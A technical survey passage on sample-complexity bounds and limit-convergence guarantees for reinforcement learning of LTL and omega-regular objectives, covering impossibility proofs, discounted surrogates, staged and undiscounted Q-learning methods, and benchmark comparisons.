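A formula is finitary if, for some fixed horizon H, the first H letters of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Safe now and at the next step" has a horizon of two letters, and "no hazard during the first 100 steps" has a horizon of 100. "Eventually reach the goal" isn't finitary, because a run that hasn't reached the goal after a billion steps may still reach it. "Never touch the hazard" isn't either, because a violation shows up after finitely many steps, but no finite number of steps can establish satisfaction. The robot's specification contains a requirement of this kind.

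Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary.

For finitary formulas, they combine the environment with an automaton that decides the formula within H steps, give a reward of 1 for acceptance, and apply an existing learner for finite-horizon rewards. An earlier and longer version of the work, by Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for General LTL Objectives Is Intractable*, has the explicit bound. With S product states and A actions, and up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs

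( S·A·H³/ε² + S²·A·H⁴/ε ) · log(1/δ)

samples. For 80 product states, four actions, H = 100 and ε = 0.05, the bracket is about 5 × 10¹³, so a PAC-learnable formula can still have a bound far beyond any training budget.

The formula contains no transition probability because a transition too rare to appear in the data is also unlikely to occur within H steps. If it has probability one in a million at each step, it occurs within 100 steps with probability at most one in 10,000, so overlooking it adds at most that much error. In an infinite run, the same transition is certain to occur if the robot keeps taking actions that could trigger it.

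### Two environments that produce the same data

The impossibility proof uses the pair of environments with swapped actions. The starting state is g, the goal is h and the dead end is q. Each action leaves g with probability p, one leading to h and the other to q. The proof shows in four steps that a learner that is reliable in both environments needs a minimum number of samples.

1. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. Both actions leave g with probability p, so the agent leaves sooner or later with probability 1, and its waiting time has the same distribution in both environments. The action it takes at that moment leads to h in one environment and to q in the other.
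2. The best satisfaction probability is 1 in both environments. If ε is below one half, an ε-optimal policy succeeds with probability above one half, and by step 1 no policy can do that in both.
3. Samples without a departure from g are equally likely in the two environments, and the learner treats them identically. Given such samples, its chances of returning an ε-optimal policy in one environment and in the other add up to at most 1. In one of them, the chance is therefore at most one half.
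4. N samples contain no departure with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In the environment from step 3, the learner thus fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, which must not exceed δ.

Solving (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 2δ for N gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1,600 samples if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p = 0.000001. For small p, it is close to log(1/(2δ))/p, so it grows about tenfold when p is divided by ten. Both environments have three states and two actions regardless of p, so no N that depends only on ε, δ and the size of the environment is large enough for every p.

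Solving the same formula for p shows that a learner with N samples from the decisive state can't be 90% reliable when the outcome may depend on a transition rarer than about 1.6/N. The first experiment of Bozkurt and colleagues used 10 million training steps, an average of 125,000 per product state, which is too few for decisive transitions rarer than about one in 78,000.

A user might instead let the learner decide when to stop, for example once it has seen a departure from g. This works if p is certain to be positive. But suppose p could also be 0. When it is, every policy is equally good and no departure ever occurs, so a stopping rule that always ends training must stop without having seen one. If the rule usually stops within a million steps when p = 0, it will usually do the same when p is one in a billion, and the learner will again have to guess.

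Yang and colleagues extend the bound to every formula that isn't finitary, using what they call an uncommittable word. This is a repeating run that satisfies the formula but would violate it if the run switched to a fixed ending, no matter how many repetitions came first, or the reverse. For the robot's specification, the repeating run stays safe forever and the ending starts with a hazard. For example, a dock might have two charging modes. At each step, one mode locks the robot safely in place with probability p, and the other tips it into the pit with probability p. A robot that doesn't know which mode is which faces the same choice as the agent at g, and the same bound applies.

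Every formula without an uncommittable word is finitary. If a deterministic Rabin automaton for such a formula had a path from an accepting cycle to a rejecting one, or the reverse, then going round the first cycle and following the path would give an uncommittable word. So no such path exists, and a run's outcome can't change once it enters a cycle. A run must enter a cycle within as many steps as the automaton has states, so that number is a horizon for the formula. The argument doesn't depend on LTL, so it also covers omega-regular objectives that LTL can't express.

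Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker impossibility result at about the same time. In their definition of PAC learning, the learner outputs a new policy after every sample, forever, and with high probability fewer than N of these policies may fail to be ε-optimal. Again, N may not depend on the transition probabilities. They show that no learner achieves this for the class of safety specifications.

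In their example, an agent can stay in its first room or move permanently to a second one. One of the rooms has a small probability d of becoming unsafe at each step, and the agent doesn't know which. No policy is nearly optimal in both cases, so more than N of the first 2N + 1 policies must be bad in the same case. If d is small enough, the learner will probably see no accident in its first 2N + 1 samples, so it outputs the same policies in both cases and exceeds the bound in one of them.

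Alur and colleagues prove their result for safety as a class, using one counterexample, and note that the proof also adapts to reachability. They leave open which individual formulas are learnable, a question Yang and colleagues settle. Because Alur and colleagues count the bad policies a learner outputs, their result is easy to relate to convergence in the limit. A learner whose satisfaction probability converges to the best possible value outputs only finitely many bad policies in each environment, but nobody can bound that number in advance for all environments.

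### How many samples existing learners needed

Yang and colleagues also measured whether existing algorithms need more samples when p is small. They used the Mungojerrie tool to test all fifteen combinations of five reward schemes and three learning algorithms. The reward schemes were one point per accepting transition, the two-discount scheme, and three versions of the construction with ζ. The algorithms were Q-learning, Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables to reduce overestimation, and SARSA(λ), which updates using the action the agent actually takes next.

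The first task was to reach h in one of the two environments above. The experiment used five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes N from 10 to 100,000. A training run counted as a success if its policy's satisfaction probability was within ε = 0.1 of the best. Training was repeated for each combination of p and N until the standard deviation of the estimated success rate was at most 0.01.

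For Q-learning with the two-discount scheme, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve for each p, and smaller values of p required more samples. Results were similar for the other algorithms. They were also similar on a second task, which used sample sizes of up to 150,000 and took place in a grid world where the agent often fails to move and some cells trap it forever.

At p = 0.001, the lower bound for 90% success is about 1,600 samples. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rates and exploration settings so that every algorithm would converge within 100,000 samples. A user who doesn't know p can't tell whether a given number of samples is enough for convergence, and so can't tune the settings this way.

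A Q-learner is likely to need more samples than the lower bound because it doesn't use all the evidence. Suppose its table starts at zero. A departure to q would identify the right action, but it brings no reward and leaves the table unchanged, so the learner has to wait for a departure to h. If it tries both actions equally often and p = 0.001, it needs about 4,600 samples for a 90% chance of seeing one. Until then the two actions are tied, and Mungojerrie chooses between tied actions at random. The resulting policy succeeds with probability 0.5, which isn't within 0.1 of the optimum. This probably explains why the curves start at 0 and not at one half.

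Yang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed for 90% success "grows exponentially" as p decreases, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. The two descriptions agree if "exponentially" refers to growth across the experiment's successive values of p, each of which is the previous one divided by about 3.2. Growth in proportion to 1/p then multiplies the sample size by about 3.2 from one value to the next. The number of samples is not exponential in 1/p, because the average wait for a departure in this environment is 1/p steps and the task needs at most a constant multiple of that.

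The user of a real system doesn't know p, so they can't tell which of the curves applies, even if the table is stable. At p = 0.000001, a learner has a 90% chance of seeing no departure in 100,000 samples. If it sees none, its values stay where they were at the start of training, which looks like convergence.

### What an accurate surrogate value leaves open

The impossibility theorem still applies when one trains on a discounted surrogate. Discounted rewards have finite-sample bounds, but these don't carry over when one converts the surrogate value back into a satisfaction probability.

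An exact optimum of the sink construction loses at most (1 − ζ) f in satisfaction probability, where f is its expected number of accepting transitions before it settles in a recurrent class. Suppose instead that a positional policy π is only within ε of the best score. Its score is then at least a\* − ε and, by the bracket inequality, at most a(π) + (1 − ζ) f, so

a\* − a(π) ≤ ε + (1 − ζ) f.

Here ε is the training error, how far the policy falls short on the surrogate. The product (1 − ζ) f is a conversion error, which comes from credit for transient accepting transitions and remains even if training is perfect. With ε = 0.05, ζ = 0.999 and f = 10, the policy loses at most 0.06. With f = 1,000, the bound is 1.05, which is uninformative because it holds for every policy.

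Raising ζ to 0.99999 would reduce the conversion error for f = 1,000 to 0.01, but a learner with the same number of samples would generally have a larger training error, ε. More training would reduce ε but not the conversion error.

The user can't determine f from the data. In the leaky state example, counting only failing runs, f is 0 if p = 0 and 0.2/p otherwise. A learner that has spent 10,000 steps in this state without leaving it can't tell p = 0 from p = 1/100,000. In the second case, f is 20,000 and the bound at ζ = 0.999 is useless.

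Standard statistics would give an upper limit for p here of about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. But f grows as p shrinks, so the user needs a lower limit on p, which is zero with no departures observed. If the learner had seen 100 departures in 10,000 steps, it could estimate p at about 0.01 and f at about 20. Data can therefore bound the conversion error only from leaks that have occurred often enough.

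The training error ε has a finite-sample bound only if the surrogate discounts every step. In the pair of environments with g, h and q, failing runs take no accepting transitions, so f is 0 and the conversion error disappears. If ε had a finite-sample bound under the sink construction, the inequality would also give a bound for "eventually reach h", which the theorem rules out. For every ζ, the probability of reaching the sink in this task equals the probability of reaching h, so the surrogate is exactly as hard to learn as the specification.

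Yang and colleagues had conjectured that these surrogates are PAC-learnable at any fixed parameter setting. The pair shows that this is false for the sink construction without a further discount. It is true for the two-discount scheme with γ below one, since software can rewrite that scheme as an ordinary discounted reward. More generally, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that any uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. Uniform continuity here means that two runs with the same long beginning must have nearly the same value, and the two-discount scheme ensures this by discounting every step.

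With γ below one, however, the surrogate also undervalues success that comes late. Let D be the difference between a\* and the surrogate value of the truly best policy. The derivation above, with γ_B in place of ζ, then gives

a\* − a(π) ≤ ε + (1 − γ_B) f + D.

D can be almost as large as 1. At γ = 0.99999 and p = 0.000001, the right action at g has a surrogate value of only about 0.09, although it reaches h with certainty. The wrong action has value 0 and never reaches h. A learner that guarantees a surrogate error of at most 0.1 may therefore return either action, so its finite-sample guarantee can hold even when the satisfaction probability is zero.

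Testing the trained policy gives firmer evidence, but only about finite stretches of time. If the robot completes 3,000 independent test runs of 1,000 steps each without touching the hazard, we can be 95% confident that its chance of touching the hazard within 1,000 steps is below one in 1,000. This bound concerns a finitary property, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. It doesn't cover anything after step 1,000 or show whether a different policy would do better.

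### The case for limit guarantees

Existing methods may still do well in most environments, because the impossibility theorem only rules out an N that works for every environment. At p = 0.1, the lower bound in the two-environment example is only 16 samples. Alur and colleagues point out that existing algorithms have been effective in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible.

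This is a good reason not to expect failure in any particular application. But it doesn't give the user a number, because the user still has to know that the environment is one of the easy ones. Engineered systems also often have rare events that decide the outcome. A valve that jams once in a million uses is an ordinary component, and specifications often include "always" because of such events. If the user does know that nothing important is that rare, stating this as an assumption can lead to a bound. For example, *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) obtains one from a single additional parameter.

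Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) that reward-based objectives have both convergence in the limit and PAC guarantees, whereas general LTL objectives have no PAC guarantee unless the learner knows something about the transition probabilities. This makes the comparison with ordinary Q-learning an incomplete reply, although people use Q-learning without much worry and it also rests on a limit theorem, which Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992.

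In practice, having a finite-sample bound makes less difference than it sounds. The bounds for discounted rewards require 10¹⁵ samples or more at the parameter values in published experiments, so few people can rely on them. But finite tests can measure discounted returns. Rewards far enough in the future add almost nothing to the return, so sufficiently long test runs show how good a policy is, whatever the transition probabilities are. For objectives that use "always" or "eventually", no run length is sufficient for all transition probabilities.

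The strongest argument for limit theorems is that they exclude rewards that stay wrong no matter how long one trains. The Rabin-pair rewards and the one-point rule both have this defect. Choosing the sink construction or the two-discount scheme instead rules out this error before any training data is collected. No experiment could do that as reliably, because Q-learning sometimes returned the right policy under the wrong reward.

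This benefit requires raising ζ as well as the number of samples. At a fixed ζ below the threshold, the learner converges to a wrong policy, just as it would with a badly designed reward. Alur and colleagues use a stricter definition of convergence in the limit for a specification, which requires the satisfaction probability of the learned policies to converge to the best possible value with probability 1 in every environment. No learner with a fixed ζ meets this definition, because every ζ is too low for some environment. In 2021, they listed as an open problem whether any learner could meet it for all LTL specifications. Palasamudram and colleagues credit the 2024 translation to average rewards with the first positive answer.

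Hahn and colleagues also claim that users of their construction can expect a "generally increasing quality of intermediate strategies" on the way to the optimal one. The error bound partly supports this, because the largest possible loss falls towards (1 − ζ) f as training reduces ε. But the actual loss can still rise between two stages of training or stay the same for a long time.

Palasamudram and colleagues prove a stronger kind of limit guarantee for reachability. Their algorithm isn't model-free, since it estimates transition probabilities. In stage k, it assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ. It then collects enough samples that, if the assumption is true, it finds a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of optimal with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Eventually the assumption becomes true and 2⁻ᵏ becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then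 on, each stage returns an exactly optimal policy unless its sampling fails. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

If the smallest transition probability is one in a million and the gap is 0.1, both conditions hold from stage 20 onwards, and the chance of any later failure is at most about two in a million. This describes when the policies become optimal much more precisely than the threshold theorems do. But calculating the number 20 requires knowing the smallest probability and the gap, and Palasamudram and colleagues stress that such stage numbers appear only in the proof and are never inputs to the algorithm. A user who stops at stage 15 therefore can't tell that the guarantee doesn't apply yet.

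## Replacing the fixed discount factor with a schedule

A user who doesn't know how high ζ or γ has to be could raise it during training, and it would eventually pass the threshold, wherever that lies. But until 2024 nobody had proved that any learner, with or without such a schedule, converges to the best satisfaction probability for every LTL specification in every finite MDP.

When Alur and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2021, they sorted the existing learners by their guarantees. Some handled only runs of a fixed, known length. Others converged only if some policy satisfied the specification with certainty. A few had PAC guarantees but needed facts about the transition probabilities, and the rest were families with a parameter such as ζ. For general specifications, every guarantee therefore relied on a hidden parameter whose correct value depends on probabilities the learner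 doesn't know.

The convergence theorem for Q-learning holds at a fixed γ. If γ keeps changing during a run, the values that the Q-table should converge to change too. Brafman and Tennenholtz, whose R-max algorithm learns average rewards, came close to a solution in 2003. Their finite-sample bound requires the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which a policy's average reward is within ε of its long-run value. They argued informally that a learner could try larger and larger guesses for this time. For a fixed ε, that gives ε-optimal policies in the limit. Exact optimality would also require shrinking ε, but the mixing time depends on ε, so it wasn't clear that the guesses would ever reach it.

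### An average reward with no parameter

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, by Le and colleagues, solves the problem in two steps. It first translates the specification into an average reward without any parameter, then learns that average reward with a rising discount factor.

The reward must depend on past transitions as well as the current one. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, it can drive the same way as a car that never went there, so any reward that depends only on the current transition gives both cars the same average. A reward machine can reward them differently because its state records whether the visit has happened.

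Suppose first that the user knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Software can then build the product with a deterministic Rabin automaton and find the accepting end components. A reward of 1 for every step inside them would not guarantee that an optimal agent meets the objective. For example, say an agent can move back and forth between two states or loop at the first, and its objective is to visit the second infinitely often. Both states belong to an accepting end component, but an agent that loops at the first forever would earn the full reward and fail the objective.

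Le and colleagues therefore use "simple" accepting end components, which have exactly one action per state. An agent that keeps to these actions visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1. Every accepting end component contains a simple one. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in a chosen simple component, and no further reward once the agent takes any other action there. Because it rewards every step, not only accepting ones, the time between accepting transitions doesn't matter. In the second Rabin counterexample, the average reward is now 1 for the safe strategy and p for the risky one.

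A learner usually doesn't know which transitions are possible, so the general machine stores the set E of product transitions that the run has taken so far. It also stores the automaton state and a flag, which starts up. At each step it applies these rules:

- It pays 1 if the flag is up and the current state lies in a simple accepting component of the graph E.
- If the agent deviates from the component's action and the resulting transition is already in E, the flag goes down.
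- If the transition is new, the machine adds it to E and the flag goes up again, because the new transition may have changed the components.

Write r(π) for the average reward of a policy π and a(π) for its satisfaction probability. The proof consists of two inequalities.

1. For every π, r(π) ≤ a(π). Every run has an average reward of 0 or 1. To get 1, it must eventually stay in one stored component and keep to its actions. With probability 1, it then takes every transition that these actions allow, so the component has no undiscovered exit and the run is accepting.
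2. For every π, some policy π′ has r(π′) ≥ a(π). It follows π until the run enters a simple accepting component of the true graph, and then keeps to that component's actions. Almost every accepting run of π enters such a component.

The best average reward therefore equals the best satisfaction probability a\*. If π is within ε of the best average reward, then a(π) ≥ r(π) ≥ a\* − ε. This eliminates the threshold and the sink construction's conversion error (1 − ζ) f.

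The drawback is the size of the machine. The robot has five location–action pairs, and without further knowledge each might lead to any of three locations. With a three-state Rabin automaton, that makes 45 possible product transitions and 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible sets E. A tabular learner has to treat E as part of the state, so its table may become far larger than the product, even though runs can reach only some of these sets. If the user knows the possible transitions, the machine needs only one state more than the automaton. Le and colleagues report no experiments.

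### Rounds with a rising discount factor

The second step is a loop. In round k, the learner calls any PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with

γₖ = 1 − 1/k, εₖ = 1/k, δₖ = 1/k².

The effective horizon in round k is k steps. With probability at least 1 − δₖ, the round returns a policy πₖ whose discounted value is within εₖ of the best. Le and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every policy from some round onwards is exactly optimal for the average reward.

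The first part of the proof shows that only finitely many rounds fail. The expected number of failures is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64,

where π is the circle constant. If infinitely many rounds failed with positive probability, this expectation would be infinite. The rounds don't have to be independent. The choice of δₖ does matter, because with δₖ = 1/k the sum would diverge. The tail of the sum also shows that the chance of any failure after round 100 is below 1%.

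The second part shows that successful rounds eventually return optimal policies. Let Δ be the gap between the best average reward w\* and the next best among deterministic positional policies. As γ approaches one, (1 − γ) times the discounted value V of each policy approaches its average reward. There are finitely many such policies, so from some round on these two numbers differ by at most Δ/4 for all of them, and (1 − γₖ)εₖ is also at most Δ/4. For an optimal policy π\*, this gives

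r(πₖ) ≥ (1 − γₖ)V(πₖ) − Δ/4
 ≥ (1 − γₖ)V(π\*) − Δ/2
 ≥ w\* − 3Δ/4.

No policy has an average reward strictly between w\* − Δ and w\*, so πₖ is optimal. ∎

The published proof has two slips here. It ends with 4Δ/3, which would not be enough, instead of 3Δ/4. It also describes the set of all memoryless policies as finite, which is true only for deterministic policies. Randomised policies can come arbitrarily close to the optimum without reaching it, so there is no gap for them. The argument holds with both corrections.

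When the robot's possible transitions are known, the slow path becomes better than the short one at a horizon of 36 steps, so every successful round from round 37 on returns the slow path. If the slow path succeeded only one time in a hundred, this would begin at round 397. Under Zurek and Chen's plug-in bound, the number of samples per round grows as k⁵, up to logarithmic factors, so round 397 needs about 140,000 times as many samples as round 37. The loop is more accurate than its proof requires, because the proof only needs (1 − γₖ)εₖ to go to zero. A constant εₖ of 1 would also work and would reduce the growth to k³.

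The proof doesn't depend much on average rewards either. It needs surrogate values that approach the right quantity for each of finitely many policies, and Bozkurt and colleagues' limit theorem provides these for the two-discount scheme. By the same argument, running that scheme in rounds, with γ = 1 − 1/k and γ_B = 1 − 1/√k in round k, converges in the limit on the ordinary product, without the exponential memory. The translation by Le and colleagues still contributes a single fixed reward that is correct in every environment and that any future average-reward algorithm could use.

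### Guessing the smallest transition probability

Palasamudram and colleagues put a different unknown on the schedule. Their staged algorithm, which learns to reach a set of target states, guesses a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities. In stage k it sets

pₖ = εₖ = δₖ = 2⁻ᵏ

for the guess, the error and the failure probability.

Each stage begins with Nₖ simulated episodes, in which the learner mostly takes the actions that looked best in the previous stage and sometimes a random one. It counts transitions and keeps a partial model of the environment. If an action has n samples, the learner lowers each observed frequency by

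c = √( ln(2/δ_P) / 2n ),

where δ_P is the permitted error for one transition. Bounded value iteration then computes two values for every state. The lower value treats the missing probability as failure and the upper value treats it as success. Suppose an action has led to the target in 800 of 1,000 samples and to a dead end in the other 200. With δ_P = 0.01, c is about 0.051, and the bounds on the action's value are 0.75 and 0.85.

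If two states form a loop with no exit, each state's upper value is computed from the other's, so both get stuck at 1. The learner therefore merges each end component it finds into a single state before it computes the bounds. To do so, it must decide that a loop has no exit, and this decision depends on the guess pₖ. An exit with probability at least pₖ would go unseen in n samples with probability at most (1 − pₖ)ⁿ. To bring this down to 0.1%, the learner needs 881 samples of an action in stage 7 and 7.2 million in stage 20. If the true exit probability is one in a million, the learner will almost certainly miss the exit in 881 samples.

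Let K_opt be the stage from which every successful stage returns an exactly optimal policy. In the earlier example, where the smallest probability is one in a million and the gap is 0.1, K_opt is 20. If the smallest probability is 0.01 instead, K_opt is 7. The learner runs the same code in both cases, and none of the counts or bounds it computes distinguish them. Palasamudram and colleagues write at one point that K_opt depends only on the gap, but in both of these cases the smallest probability determines its value.

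They also derive a lower bound on the gap for environments in which every policy eventually terminates. The bound is computed from the number of states, the number of actions and a common denominator of the probabilities. For nine states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 1/10, it is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵³, which would place K_opt at stage 174 or earlier.

The sample counts in the theorem are much too large to use. Each relevant transition needs

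32 · ln(2/δ_P) · r² / (εₖ² · pₖ²ʳ)

samples, where r is a number of steps long enough for almost all successful runs to reach the target. In stage 7, with r as small as 10, this is more than 10⁵⁰. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical Nₖ "astronomically large" and replace it in their implementation. There, Nₖ grows with k² and with the number of states discovered so far. The program collects extra samples when it suspects an end component, and it ends an episode that has found no new state for a long time. The theorems don't cover this program.

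The method still performed well in tests on nine models from a standard collection for probabilistic verification, with ten trials per model and a 36-hour limit. The learned policy reached its final quality at a median of stage 2 and a mean of 2.3, and the slowest model took seven stages. On a model with 27,766 states, the learner found an optimal policy after visiting only 3.9% of them.

On a model of the dining philosophers, a textbook problem about processes that share resources, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the learner's bounds began to close only around stage 16. During those 14 stages, the bounds were still too far apart to show that learning had finished, though someone with the true model could have checked.

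### Q-learning without a discount factor

Both methods so far restart their calculations in rounds. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, instead remove the discount factor from ordinary Q-learning. Their table has fixed values of 1 at targets and 0 at other terminal states, and starts at 0 everywhere else. The update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · max Q(s′, a′).

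With γ = 1, the usual contraction no longer holds. Chang and Bansal recover a contraction by assuming that no end component contains a non-terminal state, so every policy terminates with probability 1. Let T(s) be the longest expected time to termination from s under any policy. T(s) is finite under this assumption, and they measure the error at each state s relative to T(s).

Suppose the error at every pair (s, a) is at most e · T(s). After one exact update, the new error at (s, a) is at most e times the average of T(s′) over the possible next states, with T = 0 at terminal ones. An agent that takes a and then delays as long as possible needs one step plus this average, which can't exceed T(s). The average is therefore at most T(s) − 1, and the new error is at most

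e · (T(s) − 1) = e · T(s) · (1 − 1/T(s)).

Each exact update thus multiplies the relative error by at most 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest T(s). A standard argument about averaging noise extends this to sampled updates if the learning rates satisfy the usual two conditions and exploration continues.

T_max acts as an effective horizon, but the learner never needs to know it. If the dock and the pit are terminal, the robot can delay for ten steps on average, so the factor is 0.9. If the slow path succeeds one time in a hundred, the factor becomes 0.99. In both cases the table approaches the correct values, 1 for the slow path and 0.8 for the short one, so there is no threshold that the discount factor must exceed. Once every error is below half the smallest difference between an optimal and a suboptimal action, the greedy policy is exactly optimal. The exploring policy that collects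 the data never becomes optimal, because it keeps taking random actions.

Chang and Bansal present this as the first model-free method with a limit guarantee for reachability, and they class the earlier algorithms as model-based. The staged algorithm is model-based, but the loop of Le and colleagues can use any PAC learner for discounted rewards. Q-learning has a PAC bound when a simulator can start in any state, so the loop doesn't have to store transition probabilities. The new method's more distinctive achievement is using neither a model nor a discount factor.

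They tested it on the same nine models, with five random seeds and a 36-hour limit. Their better version stores each episode and applies the updates from the last step to the first. The fourth column of the table comes from experiments by Palasamudram and colleagues, and the last two come from experiments by Chang and Bansal, who ran both methods.

| Model | States | Best value | Staged algorithm: samples until the policy settled | Staged algorithm: samples until value error stayed below 0.01 | Undiscounted Q-learning: samples until value error stayed below 0.01 |
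|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 7 | 1 | 55 | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 5 |
| ij.10 | 1,023 | 1 | 822,547 | not reached | 68 |
| consensus.2 | 272 | 1 | 397,467 | not reached | 100 |
| philosophers.3 | 956 | 1 | 35,487 | not reached | at most 215 |
| firewire | 623 | 1 | 3,377,329 | not reached | 215 |
| rabin.3 | 27,766 | 1 | 453,868 | 9.3 × 10⁸ | 7 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 9,950,147 | not reached | 10⁴ |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.5 | 569,282,328 | not reached | 10⁷ |
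| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00002 | 11,732 | not reached | 1 |

The last two columns differ by factors of millions, but they compare the accuracy of values. The staged algorithm often finds a good policy long before its bounds close. On ij.3, it found one after 55 samples.

The tiny counts for the first six models are also weak evidence of how well the method chooses actions. Chang and Bansal explain these counts with a theorem that applies when every terminal state the agent can reach is a target. Since every policy terminates under their assumption, every policy is then optimal, and the learner only has to propagate the value 1 from the target back to the start. On zeroconf, the best value is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 is already within 0.01 of it. The final error is also 0.00002, so the estimate was apparently still about 0 after 36 hours. Pacman and csma are more informative tests,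 and the method does well on both.

Applying the updates in the order they occur works much worse. On firewire, where the target is at least 76 steps away, the estimate for the initial state was still wrong by 1.0 after 280 million samples, although every episode had reached the target. The learning rate is one over the number of visits, and by the time the target's value propagates back to an early state, that state's estimate has already averaged many zeros.

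With the same learning rate, value estimates also converge slowly in the small environment of Yang and colleagues, where the right action leads from g to h with probability p and otherwise stays at g. At p = 0.01, the expected estimate after a million tries of that action is about 0.13, while the correct value is 1. The greedy policy is right from the first time the agent moves from g to h. The policy can therefore be optimal while the value estimate is still poor, as with the dining philosophers.

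### From reaching a target to an omega-regular objective

Palasamudram and colleagues say that a learner with a limit guarantee for reachability "immediately induces one" for all LTL and omega-regular specifications, and Chang and Bansal make the same claim. In their argument, graph algorithms first find the winning region, the set of product states from which some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. The learner then maximises the probability of reaching that region.

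Both the graph algorithms and the procedure that merges end components require knowledge of which transitions are possible. Chang and Bansal applied the merging procedure to pacman, csma and zeroconf before training. Their method also requires merging for the robot, because the robot can stay at the dock forever without committing, which makes T infinite.

An incomplete graph can cause large errors. If the leaky state's exit probability is one in a million, the learner has a 99% chance of seeing no exit in 10,000 steps there. In that case, the leaky state is a closed accepting component of the observed graph and belongs to the winning region, so action a gets the value 1. The learner then prefers a to b, even though a's true value is 0.8 and b succeeds with probability 0.9.

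This problem disappears in the limit. A learner that keeps exploring and restarting eventually sees every possible transition with probability 1. If it recomputes the winning region whenever its graph changes, the region is correct from some finite time on, and the reachability guarantee then applies. The claim therefore holds with some extra work, which matters most for the model-free learner because it has to store the observed graph. In the worst case, that takes one bit for every combination of state, action and next state, and the method's main advantage was avoiding storage of that order.

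The sink construction gives another route, because it turns the specification into a reachability problem without any graph. It brings back ζ, so ζ needs a schedule as well. Suppose the staged algorithm uses 1 − ζ = 2^(−k/2) in stage k. By the bracket inequality, a successful stage then loses at most

2⁻ᵏ + 2^(−k/2) · f_max

in satisfaction probability, which eventually falls below the gap. In the leaky example with p = 0.01, the gap is 0.1 and f_max is 100, and this bound is small enough from stage 20 on. Reachability alone, with the same smallest probability and gap, needed only stage 7. The undiscounted Q-learner can't take this route without a graph, since the robot's failed states form an end component from which it never reaches the sink.

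### Values, policies and regret

Le and colleagues prove that "almost surely there exists" a round k₀ after which every policy is optimal for the average reward. Because the translation preserves optimality, these policies are also optimal for the specification. Palasamudram and colleagues misread this theorem as showing only that the values of the policies get arbitrarily close to the optimum, and they describe their own guarantee as stronger.

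For learners that return deterministic positional policies, the two guarantees are the same. Such policies have only finitely many different values, so a sequence of them can approach the best value only by reaching it and staying there. Palasamudram and colleagues express their stage K_opt in terms of the smallest probability and the gap, whereas k₀ in the other proof depends on how quickly discounted values approach average rewards, which is harder to interpret.

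Regret-free learning offers a different guarantee, that the learner's regret per episode (its average shortfall from the best policy) goes to zero. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani published a regret-free algorithm for LTL in 2025. Palasamudram and colleagues consider its guarantee much weaker than their own because it permits infinitely many suboptimal policies. For example, a learner that fails only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops failing, but its average shortfall still goes to zero because the failures become increasingly rare, with only 1,000 in the first million episodes.

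In another respect, regret is the stricter measure, because it counts performance during learning. The staged algorithm and the undiscounted Q-learner both keep taking random actions, so their average shortfall need not go to zero even after the policies they return have become optimal. This doesn't matter if a robot learns in a simulator, but if it learns in a real building with a pit, low regret may matter more than a perfect final policy.

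### When to stop

In theory, all these methods run forever, and the user can't tell from a schedule when the optimal rounds have begun. Le and colleagues' loop doesn't test for this. The other two methods have practical stopping rules, but both rules can stop the run too early.

Chang and Bansal's published pseudocode stops training after the first episode in which no table entry changes by more than a small threshold. If the robot takes the short path in its first episode and lands in the pit, every entry stays at its initial value of 0, so training ends with nothing learned. In their experiments, they instead stopped a run once its table had stayed within 0.001 of the true values for three checks in a row, which requires already knowing those values.

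Palasamudram and colleagues stop when the gap between the upper and lower bounds has hardly shrunk since the previous stage. They also had to set a minimum number of stages, because in some experiments the bounds improve only after many samples. A more cautious user could wait until the bounds nearly meet. This test would be sound if pₖ were a correct lower limit on the transition probabilities. If pₖ is too high, the learner may have merged a loop that has a rare exit, and the bounds can then converge to a wrong value.

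If stage 7 uses the full theoretical number of samples and every nonzero transition probability is at least 1/128, then with probability at least 127/128 the policy after that stage is within 1/128 of the best. Further stages weaken the condition on transition probabilities and tighten the other numbers, but the learner can never confirm that condition from its own data, so it has to come from someone who knows how the system works.

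## Obtaining a finite-sample bound by changing the objective or the assumptions

An engineer who has to choose the number of samples before training can't calculate it from the robot's specification and the size of its environment, because no finite bound depends on those alone. To get a bound, the engineer has to change the objective or supply facts about the environment that the learner can't check.

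### Judging the run at a fixed time

If a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether a run satisfies a specification, the specification has a finite-sample bound whatever the transition probabilities are. To get such a bound, an engineer can end each run after H steps and specify what should have happened by then. The most popular logic for these specifications, LTLf, applies the LTL operators to finite runs.

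This can make different objectives equivalent. Alur, Bastani and colleagues note in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) that G F p ("p infinitely often") and F G p ("p forever from some point on") then both mean that p holds at the last step. A robot that should keep visiting a place therefore gets the same objective as one that should eventually stay there.

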